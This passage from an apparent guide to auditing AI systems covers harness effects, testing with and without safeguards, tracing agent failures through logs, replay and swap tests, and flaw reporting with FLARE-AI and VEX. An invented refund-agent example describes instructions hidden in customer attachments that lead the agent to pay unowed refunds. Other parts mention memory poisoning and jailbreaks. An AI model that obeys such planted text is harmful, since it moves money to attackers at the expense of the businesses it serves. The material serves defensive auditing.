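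An integrator can act on a result like this because it controls the harness and can stop the harness from dropping text. The model's developer can do much less about text lost in somebody else's software.

Gringras built simple harnesses for the study and scored answers to questions rather than actions, so the 7.3-point drop can't be applied to an agent with access to a bank account. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, was also the main model used to build the testing software, but leaving it out still gives a drop of 5.6 points under map-reduce. The differences between models are the more useful result for an auditor, because they mean that a score for one configuration is a poor guide to another.

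### How the harness changes what an agent can do

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 22 pairings of a newer model with a working agent harness on three sets of computer tasks, for a total of 66 configurations. They measured task success, not whether the agent behaved safely.

On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 57.1% in the OpenHands harness and 30.2% in the PI harness. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, succeeding at 60.3%, compared with 49.2% in OpenHands. The comparison used 63 tasks and counted one run of each, so GPT-6 Astra's gain of seven tasks could be partly luck. Claude's loss of 17 tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

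Some of the causes Li and colleagues found are mundane. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of those, Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete command.

Task success matters for safety when a test measures how much damage a model could do. A tester who ran Claude Opus 5 only in PI would have seen about half the success rate it had in OpenHands. A similar shortfall in a test of hacking ability could make a dangerous model look harmless. Using the developer's own harness doesn't solve this, because Claude scored only 49.2% on these tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code. It is worth trying several harnesses and reporting the best result when testing maximum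 ability, but a test of a particular product has to use that product's harness.

### The dispute over election answers

AI companies have twice responded to criticism of their models' election answers by pointing out which version the critics had tested. In February 2024, AI Democracy Projects (2024), a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, published a test of five models. Experts, including state and local election officials, rated more than 130 answers to voters' questions. They judged about half inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*.

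The testers used the companies' APIs, and two companies said this was why the testers had not seen the election safeguards. Representatives of Meta and Google said they expected the public chatbots to best reflect their work on accuracy. Anthropic said its safeguards would reach its chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later.

Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how reporters then put six of the questions to four public chatbots. Meta AI linked to a federal government website every time, and Gemini suggested a Google search. These answers were not very informative, but they weren't wrong, so Meta and Google had a point. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to send voters to particular election websites, but their chatbots never did so in this test. Anthropic said "a couple of bugs" had delayed its safeguard.

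Even so, ChatGPT and Claude correctly answered some questions that their API versions had got wrong. Through the API, GPT-4 had said that a voter in Texas could wear a MAGA hat to the polls. The public ChatGPT correctly said that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate within 100 feet of a polling place. The comparison is imperfect because the reporters used the free ChatGPT 3.5 instead of GPT-4, and the companies had already seen the questions.

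The same argument came up again in 2026, when Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good on seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into a mistake such as missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

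In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web.

If Anthropic is right, voters who use its own chatbot may be better protected than the test suggests, but companies that build on the API don't get all the same safeguards. A firm making a voter guide with Claude would have to add its own search of official websites or send every question about deadlines to the local election office. Anthropic would have to tell such firms which safeguards the API lacks, or add them to it.

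If the nonprofit is right, the chatbot's safeguards did little for these questions, and Anthropic has to fix its own product as well. It could make Claude check an official source before answering. Firms building on the API would still need their own safeguards, but would have less reason to copy Anthropic's.

To settle this, someone would have to ask both versions the same questions and publish both error rates. They would have to test both versions on the same day because the right answers can change.

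### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report tests of dangerous abilities both before and after they add safeguards. A model can pass a test because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability but refuses to use it, and the two cases call for different precautions. A model that refuses becomes dangerous if somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. One that lacks the ability may be safe for now even with weak safeguards, but its successor might not be.

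Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
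|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

OpenAI's o1 looks like GPT-4o if judged only by its knowledge, and like Gemini 1.5 Pro if judged only by its compliance. Only the two results together show that o1's safety depended heavily on its refusals, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to protect the weights.

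The two results are also useful to different people. A developer needs the result without safeguards to decide whether it can publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them can train the refusals out. An integrator renting the model mostly needs the result with safeguards. The difference between the two results shows how much the safeguards contribute, and so how much a gap in them would matter.

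Testing the system both with and without safeguards has drawbacks. The developer has to pay for two sets of tests, some of which need scarce experts. It also has to create and guard a version of the model that rarely refuses, which would be more useful to a thief than the ordinary one. Publishing a high score can show attackers which model is worth jailbreaking. Readers may also take a result without safeguards as a description of the product, a mistake AI companies complained about in the election tests.

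Limited publication reduces some of these drawbacks. Bowen and colleagues want developers to disclose at least whether a model crosses a threshold for dangerous ability that they set in advance. They also want government institutes to be able to run their own tests on the version without safeguards, under strict security.

Building a model that never refuses seems worth the effort when testing for abilities such as helping to make a chemical weapon, but not when testing for wrong polling hours or flattery. An integrator can still learn something by switching off its own filters in a private test copy, which takes little work and exposes no users to unfiltered output.

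### Start with the recipient

Testing all four versions of every system would be slow and expensive. An auditor can get most of the benefit from two well-chosen tests:

1. **Name the intended recipient.** Decide which party the finding is for and what change that party could make.
2. **Test the configuration that the recipient controls.** Use its current settings, and leave the other parties' components as users get them.
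3. **Add one comparison.** Change the part that would most affect what the recipient does next.
4. **Treat both versions alike.** Use the same requests and scoring, run the tests close together in time, and repeat each request several times, since chatbots don't always give the same answer twice.

| Recipient | Main test | Comparison | If only the main test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The hosted model with default settings | An earlier version of the model | The update probably introduced the failure |
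| Host | The model with the host's filters on | The same model with the filters off | The filters are probably causing the failure, for example by blocking harmless requests |
| Integrator | The finished application | The hosted model on its own | The integrator's prompts, tools or harness are probably involved |
| Deployer | The application with the deployer's own documents and settings | The supplier's standard version | The deployer's documents or settings are probably involved |

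If both versions fail, the recipient may still be able to help. For example, an integrator whose model fails on its own can add a filter or switch models. One comparison is usually enough to decide whom to approach, but finding the exact component at fault may take a series of swap tests, which repeat the failed test with one component changed each time.

An auditor who can't test the real application often enough may consider building a copy. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, advise against relying on one unless the auditor knows both the underlying model and the system prompt. If the real chatbot has separate guardrails, testing the copy won't show how the chatbot handles anything those guardrails are meant to catch. Harvey and colleagues also recommend checking the copy against the original, which the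 auditor can do by asking both the same small set of questions.

When the auditor doesn't yet know who could fix a failure, the finished application is usually the best place to start. A failure there can reach users whichever component causes it, and the integrator can normally respond, even if only by taking the product off sale.

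## Finding the component that a fix must change

A failed test of a finished application shows that something in it has to change. The fault could be in the model, the system prompt, a retrieved document, a tool or the permissions, and these often belong to different companies. An investigator can narrow down the cause by reading the record of the failed run, replaying the run with one action changed, or repeating the whole test with one component changed. Reading the record takes the least work but gives the weakest evidence. Most research on this is about agents, because an agent can take dozens of steps between its mistake and the visible failure.

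### Reading the record of a run

A *log*, or transcript, records what went into a run, what the agent did at each step and what came out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts these contents by the component that produced them: the test itself, the harness or the model. An investigator can use the same sorting to get from a suspicious line to the company behind it. A simple way to read a log is as follows:

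1. Start at the visible failure, such as a payment that should not have gone out, and work back to the earliest step that looks wrong.
2. Read the steps around it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests, for example, five turns before and five after, which can help more than reading the whole transcript.
3. Note where the information behind that step came from. It could be the user's message, the system prompt, a tool's output, a retrieved document or the agent's stored memory. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) treats all of these as possible causes and ranks them.
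4. Look for the same step in runs that succeeded. If it is just as common there, it probably did not cause the failure.

Nobody can read thousands of logs in full. *Seven simple steps* recommends picking out runs that hit an error or a limit, and successful runs that finished suspiciously quickly, since in those the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

An incomplete log can lead an investigator to contact the wrong company. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which poisoned text in an agent's shared memory looked like misalignment in the model. An investigator who made that mistake would contact the developer, although the integrator usually controls the memory. Another common gap is that a safeguard records whether it blocked or allowed something but not why, so the safety team cannot compare its failures.

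### How often readers find the right step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of log reading. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, three experts named the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The researchers then gave the logs to language models, whose best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

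Newer models and methods do much better, as two papers from October 2026 show. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) simply asked current models to find the mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues) introduced EMFA, a method that uses the much older GPT-4o. EMFA works back from the wrong answer through the steps that fed into it, picks at most four suspect steps, and has the model judge whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

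| Who reads the log | Agent, shorter logs | Step, shorter logs | Agent, longer logs | Step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The first two rows come from Liao and colleagues. The others come from Zheng and colleagues, who appear to have used only about half of the logs. All of their scores on the longer logs are multiples of 1/28, so Opus 4.8 correctly named the step in just one more of those logs than Opus 5 did.

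Even the best readers name the wrong step about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones. They are better at naming the agent, but that often isn't enough to find the remedy holder, because the agents in one of these systems often run on the same model. Knowing that the web-browsing agent made the mistake doesn't show whether the cause was a weak model or a bad prompt.

Models may be able to improve at this without learning anything new. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. The classifier for Qwen 7B found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, while the model found it in at most 14.3% when asked. An investigator needs the model's weights to use this method.

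Real logs can be far longer than those in Who&When, which average 22 steps. The 1,140 failures in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that models reading long logs tend to settle on a plausible mistake before looking at all the evidence. People presumably do this too.

The experts' labels are also judgements, so one alternative is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor called Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. The resulting labels are much more certain, but an inserted error may look different from one an agent makes itself.

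### Why naming the last step can score well

A high score on this kind of test can also come from a quirk in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a rule that always names the last step, without using the log. On three sets of simulated customer-service runs, it matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the logs, matched the label less often on all three sets.

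Most of those agents had given up, either stopping or handing the customer to a human while the task was still possible. No single step had ruined the run, so by convention the label went on the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, Naagarajan and Streif could confirm a real decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

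This quirk does not undermine every benchmark, as the same rule scores only 12% on the longer logs in Who&When. The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step also varied from none to 87%, depending on the agent and the task, so an investigator may find that no single step was decisive. An agent that gave up, for example, may need a better model or clearer instructions throughout. A safety failure such as an unauthorised payment is more likely to have a decisive step, because the agent did something harmful at a particular moment.

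### Replaying a run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. Somebody has to change the suspected cause and see what happens. Replay does this for a single run:

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings (files, databases, conversation) to their state just before the suspicious step.
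2. Replace that one action and let the same agent continue on its own to the end.
3. Return to the same point, repeat the agent's *original* action, and again let it continue.
4. Do both several times and compare how often the agent succeeds.

The third step works like a placebo in a drug trial. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so some would recover on a second attempt no matter what the investigator changed.

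The investigator can also change what the agent has seen instead of what it did, for example by keeping a piece of text the same but changing its apparent source. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, this relabelling made models openly correct a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. For a suspected prompt injection, the investigator could remove the planted sentence from the document and leave everything else unchanged.

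A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state omits something that affects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different moments. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

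An investigator who only compared the copies would have missed the problem. But the problem never changed the final grade in this experiment, which used a fixed script instead of a language model, so its practical importance is unclear. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. If so, the investigator has to compare success rates over repeated runs, including some in which nothing has changed.

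### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to test how well language models diagnose failures. "RCA" stands for root-cause analysis. The diagnosing model reads the log of a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. Its score is:

*success rate after the replacement action − success rate after replaying the original action*

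In one run, a required email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five with its original action. These diagnoses therefore scored +80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent never succeeded with that change, compared with three of five attempts with its original action, so this diagnosis scored −60 points.

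Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In the placebo condition, which repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. A useless diagnosis would have looked fairly good if this rate had not been subtracted.

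Always naming the last step is a poor strategy under this scoring, because the agent has to succeed afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last. Agreement with other readers was a weak predictor of successful repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

These are task failures rather than safety failures. Agents in a simulated online shop made honest mistakes, such as refunding the wrong amount, with no attacker involved. One small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The results therefore don't establish that models can diagnose a prompt injection or a dangerous answer equally well. The method should carry over to any failure where the investigator can restore the earlier state and check automatically whether the harm occurred.

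A successful repair also doesn't have to be at the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would fix the run. This helps an auditor because each repair suggests a different remedy. The integrator could show the agent the policy every time, or add a check on the amount before any money goes out.

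A model that diagnoses failures well afterwards may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they happened, with permission to replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosis but the worst of the five at supervision, scoring 14.5 points lower than it had when diagnosing the same failing runs afterwards. An integrator that wants a second model to watch its agent should test how well that model supervises live runs.

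### Swap tests

Replay can identify a step, but a company has to repair a component. A swap test works as follows:

1. Run the requests that caused the failure on the current version, often enough to estimate a failure rate.
2. Change one component and repeat the test.
3. Subtract the new failure rate from the old one and work out how much of the difference could be chance.
4. Put the original component back before trying the next one.

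*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a model with the same prompts and rules for transferring money, first as a chatbot that could only write and then as an agent with working tools. Any difference in how often the model broke the rules therefore had to come from access to the tools.

Swapping the harness can matter just as much for safety. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 for safety in the Claude Code harness and 62.3 in Codex CLI. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the choice of harness could change the success rate of attacks on the same model more than fourfold.

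A swap can also replace one failure with another. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that a different harness often changed the type of mistake an agent made rather than making all mistakes more or less common. The tester should count each type separately, because an unchanged total may hide a large change.

Running these tests requires control over the components being swapped. An outside auditor could swap the model in FoloToy's Kumma bear but not the bear's topic rules. The integrator can usually swap more components than anyone else.

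### An invented example: the refund agent

All the figures in this example are invented. A retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A software company, the integrator, built the agent around another company's model. Customers can attach documents to their requests, and an auditor plants hidden instructions in some of these documents to pay refunds that nobody is owed. In 60 of 400 runs, the agent follows the instructions and the refund is paid.

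The logs show the agent opening the attachment and then paying. This makes the attachments an obvious suspect, but it leaves open whether to change the model, the prompt, the handling of documents or the payment process. With the integrator's help, the auditor repeats the 400 runs with each change in turn:

| Change | Runs that fail | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | Who can make the change |
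|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (15%) | | |
| Another model | 48 (12%) | 3 (−1.7 to 7.7) | Integrator |
| New system prompt | 52 (13%) | 2 (−2.8 to 6.8) | Integrator |
| Filter on documents | 20 (5%) | 10 (5.9 to 14.1) | Integrator |
| Human approval of refunds | 4 (1%) | 14 (10.4 to 17.6) | Retailer, once the integrator has added an approval step |

If *p* is the old failure rate, *q* the new one and *n* the number of runs of each version, the interval is:

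*(p − q) ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]*

For the filter, *p* is 0.15, *q* is 0.05 and *n* is 400. The square root is 0.0209, so the margin is 4.1 points on either side of 10.

The intervals for the other model and the new prompt both include zero, so the test doesn't establish whether either change had an effect. If the other model's true reduction is 3 points, the auditor would need about 2,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

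The filter and human approval both clearly help, and approval helps 4 points more (1.7 to 6.3). But approval requires staff to look at every refund, and they may become less careful after the first few hundred. The retailer could require approval straight away and relax it for small refunds once the integrator's filter is working.

The auditor also has to measure how much each change harms honest customers. A filter that threw away every attachment would stop all of these attacks, but it would also block many legitimate claims. The intervals are calculated as if the 400 runs were independent. If the auditor used only 20 different attachments and ran each one 20 times, the results would depend heavily on those 20, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals indicate.

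### Why the developer should still be told

Changing the model made little measurable difference, but swapping models doesn't measure what retraining would achieve. The integrator would therefore be wrong to conclude from this result that the model isn't the problem and to leave its developer out of the fix.

A swap compares two finished models, which may share the same weakness. If every model on the market obeyed about 12% to 15% of these attachments, no swap would help much. A developer that trained against them might still cut the rate considerably. A swap also changes everything about the model at once. The integrator wrote its prompt and tools for the old model, and they may work poorly enough with the new one to hide a real improvement.

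A better result from the swap would also have been hard to interpret. If the other model had failed in only 10 runs, the integrator would have had a good reason to switch, but the original developer would not have learned which part of its training to change or how long the work would take. To find out what retraining can do, the developer has to train a new version and run the same 400 cases on it.

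Human approval lets staff refuse the payments, but the model remains just as easy to trick, and other companies may use it to pay invoices with nobody checking. The written report therefore goes to the retailer, the integrator and the developer. The developer also needs the attachments that tricked the agent.

### When the fault lies between components

All three methods assume that an investigator can change one component and learn something about it. Neumann and Singh object that the parts of an AI system often can't be separated this way. They borrow the image of a blended soup. If a salad tastes wrong, the cook can take out an ingredient, but in a soup the ingredients have mixed, and the bad taste may come from the combination.

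Their example is an imaginary mental health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service uses these to classify the situation as a mental health crisis, and another model writes a response to the crisis. The employee was having a bad day and now has a formal report on file, even though each component could pass its own tests.

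Neumann and Singh conclude that auditors should test components in combination as well as separately. Their paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often faults of this kind occur, but experiments confirm that components can interact strongly. Gringras found that changing the harness shifted one model's score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points. Li and colleagues tested 66 configurations and found that the best harness depended on the model.

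Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessForge*, measured an interaction directly. They improved a harness and a small model together over several rounds, and then tried every combination of old and new versions on a set of tool-use tasks:

| Combination | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original model, original harness | 69.3% |
| Final harness, earlier models (average) | 71.9% |
| Final model, earlier harnesses (average) | 71.1% |
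| Final model, final harness | 77.2% |

The final model and the final harness each added only about 2 or 3 points when paired with an earlier version of the other, while the two together added almost 8. Someone who tested each change alone would have thought both were barely worth making. Chen and colleagues had trained the model to suit this harness, so most pairs of components probably interact less. Like ReplayRCA, the study measured task success, not safety.

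The same could happen with the refund agent. The other model prevented 12 failures and the new prompt prevented 8, so if their effects added up, using both would leave 40 failures. Suppose using both left only 12. The new prompt might put marks around each attachment and include a rule that nothing inside the marks is an instruction. The old model ignores the marks. The other model follows the rule, but the old prompt didn't include the marks. The extra benefit of combining the two changes would be 7 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 13.0, which is wide because the estimate depends on four failure rates, each with chance error.

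An auditor can find such effects by testing pairs of changes, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 400 runs for each version, the costs are:

| Changes under test | Original and each change alone | All pairs, in addition | Every possible combination, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 runs | 6 pairs, 2,400 runs | 6,400 runs |
| 10 | 4,400 runs | 45 pairs, 18,000 runs | 409,600 runs |

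People's time may cost more than computer time. Three of the six pairs for the refund agent include human approval, and those three require 1,200 runs. If a person spends a minute on each run, that takes 20 hours.

It makes sense to test only the pairs that matter, such as changes the company plans to install together (the filter and human approval) and components that pass information directly to each other (the prompt and the model). Testing pairs can still miss a fault that depends on three components at once, as the mental health chatbot's fault might. It also covers only the components the tester knows about, so it can miss tools that an agent chooses during the run.

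The objection makes causes harder to establish than remedies. Even if nobody can say whether the refund agent's fault "belongs" to the model or the prompt, the filter cut failures from 60 to 20 in the current system, and the integrator can install it. But the integrator can't assume the filter will work as well with the developer's next model. The integrator has the filter and the developer has the new model, so they can test the two together before release only if the developer gives the integrator early access to the model or the integrator gives the developer a copy of the filter.

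## Writing a report that the recipient can act on

Most published documents about an AI model's safety are written for a general reader. They include model cards, *system cards* (longer accounts of the tests a developer ran before release) and benchmark tables comparing several models' scores. These documents can help an integrator choose a model, but they are a poor way to get a particular failure fixed.

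In the invented refund-agent case, the developer's system card might give the share of planted instructions that the model obeyed in the developer's own tests. The integrator would learn that the danger exists, but not that its own agent pays out on 15% of poisoned attachments or that a document filter would help. A *flaw report* is a structured record of one finding, written for the people who must respond to it, and it has to supply the missing information:

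| | Model card or system card | Benchmark table | Flaw report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Anyone considering the model | Anyone comparing models | A named company, and if possible a team |
| Configuration | The model, usually in the developer's own test setup | Usually one standard setup for every model | The exact versions, prompts, safeguards, harness and settings |
| Suspected component | The model, by default | None | A named component, with the evidence |
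| Proposed remedy | General advice on use | None | A change that this recipient can make |
| Deadline | None | None | A date for a reply |

A flaw report also has to get through *triage*, where the recipient first decides whether the report is valid, how urgent it is and who should handle it. A good finding can fail at this stage if the reader can't tell which product it concerns.

### A standard form for AI flaws

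*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) announced a proposal by 34 authors for a standard AI flaw report. Each report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags to help set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, the reporter should also say how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. The proposal included a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to pass each report to every affected party. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the team planned to build a prototype website for submitting reports.

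That work led to FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 existing schemes for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These came from AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. The researchers counted the fields in each form and checked which of nearly 30 kinds of information it collected. Six of the 12 are below, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

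| Form | Required fields | Fields in all | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google, security flaws in AI | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

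The number of fields is a poor guide to how much information a form collects. OpenAI's seven-field security form covers more kinds of information than its content form, which has about twice as many fields. The people who designed FLARE-AI's form also wrote the list used to score it, so its high score in the last column is less impressive than it looks.

Three of the 12 schemes let people report anonymously, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' models.

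The forms' most relevant gap for getting a flaw fixed is in how they identify the system. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the reporter's location, which can determine the applicable law. Claude, for example, has several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, the API or another company's product. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the reporter to add the rest in a free-text box. Wang and colleagues' comparison of chatbots and APIs showed that the channel alone can change a model's behaviour, so a developer that tries to reproduce the flaw in the wrong channel may not find it.

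Even a form designed to fix this can leave unclear which part of a system an attack needs. Longpre and colleagues provide a sample report about an attack that copies part of a model's weights. It lists the affected system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", so the reader has to work out from the free-text sections that the attack needs the API.

#### How the form works

The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked security researchers to try early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who file reports generally wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more information.

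FLARE-AI's answer is to ask for little at first and show further questions only when they apply. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the third answer is yes, the form stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, six of which are required: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description of the flaw, its impact and the time. The optional fields include contact details, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the failure rate and the session identifier, which lets a developer find the conversation in its own logs.

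The experts' comments improved some of the wording. Reporters worried that a field called "policy violations" would sound like an admission that they had broken the rules, so it became "potential policy violations". The form also asks separately about harm to individuals and harm to society, because some behaviors, such as flattery, may do little damage in one conversation but a lot across millions.

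Academic researchers doubted that reporters could tell whether a flaw came from the training data or the system prompt, especially in a closed system. They suggested making such questions optional and asking for the reporter's best assessment. That is sensible for a member of the public, but an auditor who has run swap tests has evidence about the cause and should include it.

### How FLARE-AI chooses recipients

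FLARE-AI can save a report as JSON-LD, a file format that labels each piece of information so that other organisations' software can read it. The tool uses these labels to suggest recipients. If the reporter has named a particular model, it automatically lists the model's developer and the relevant security teams, databases and coordinators. (A *coordinator* is a body that passes a report to every affected party and manages the timing of disclosure.) Security flaws go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, and harms that have already happened go to incident databases. The kind of impact can determine whether a developer's security, privacy or user-support team gets the report.

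Reporters can change the list before sending anything, or download the file and deliver it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers.

Choosing recipients by model works well when the developer has to make the repair. It works less well for the refund agent, because the list would include the model's developer but probably not the integrator or the retailer. The recipients that Longpre and colleagues describe are mainly AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. Their list of experts has no category for companies that build or use applications based on someone else's model, and they leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through the AI supply chain.

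A coordinator can fill part of this gap. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to handle software flaws. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. That would help when a flaw affects many products, but when it affects only one, it is simpler for the auditor to add the integrator and deployer by hand.

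When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, it sent reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The form still produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. A reporter should send the file directly to any recipient that has not confirmed it is connected to FLARE-AI.

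### VEX: which products does the flaw affect?

A flaw in a model may be harmless in one product and serious in another. Ordinary software has the same problem, because thousands of products can contain the same faulty component. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) lets a supplier tell its customers whether a flaw affects its product, so they don't waste time on one that can't hurt them.

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines a VEX statement as a declaration about one flaw in one or more products. It must give one of four statuses:

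- **Not affected:** customers need to do nothing. The supplier has to explain why.
- **Affected:** the supplier has to include a statement, which should describe what customers can do about the flaw.
- **Fixed:** the product contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** the supplier doesn't know yet.

VEX has no default status, so customers can't infer whether a product is affected when its supplier hasn't issued a statement. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing one as a business decision for most suppliers. An auditor who wants to know which other products have the same flaw should therefore ask the supplier.

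CISA lists five standard reasons for "not affected". They were written for program code, and only some of them suit a model that obeys instructions planted in documents:

| Reason in VEX | Nearest equivalent for planted instructions | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The product doesn't contain the component | The product uses a different model | Poorly, since the other model may have the same weakness |
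| The supplier left out the faulty code | The supplier removed the behaviour from the weights | Poorly, since nobody can easily confirm that it has gone |
| The faulty code never runs | The product never gives the model documents from outside | Well |
| An attacker can't control the faulty code | Only the company's own staff can write the documents | Well, if their accounts are secure |
| Built-in protections stop the attack | A filter removes the instructions | Only if the filter stops every known attack |

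The two reasons that carry over well are about how the application is built, so an integrator can check them without knowing how often the model fails. The first reason is usually convincing for software, but in the refund-agent tests a different model obeyed the planted instructions in 48 runs instead of 60.

The last reason causes the most trouble because CISA requires built-in protections to "completely prevent exploitation based on known attack vectors". The refund agent still failed 20 times in 400 runs with its filter, so the integrator would have to declare the product "affected" both before and after installing the filter. A retailer who read only the status would not learn that the filter had prevented two thirds of the failures.

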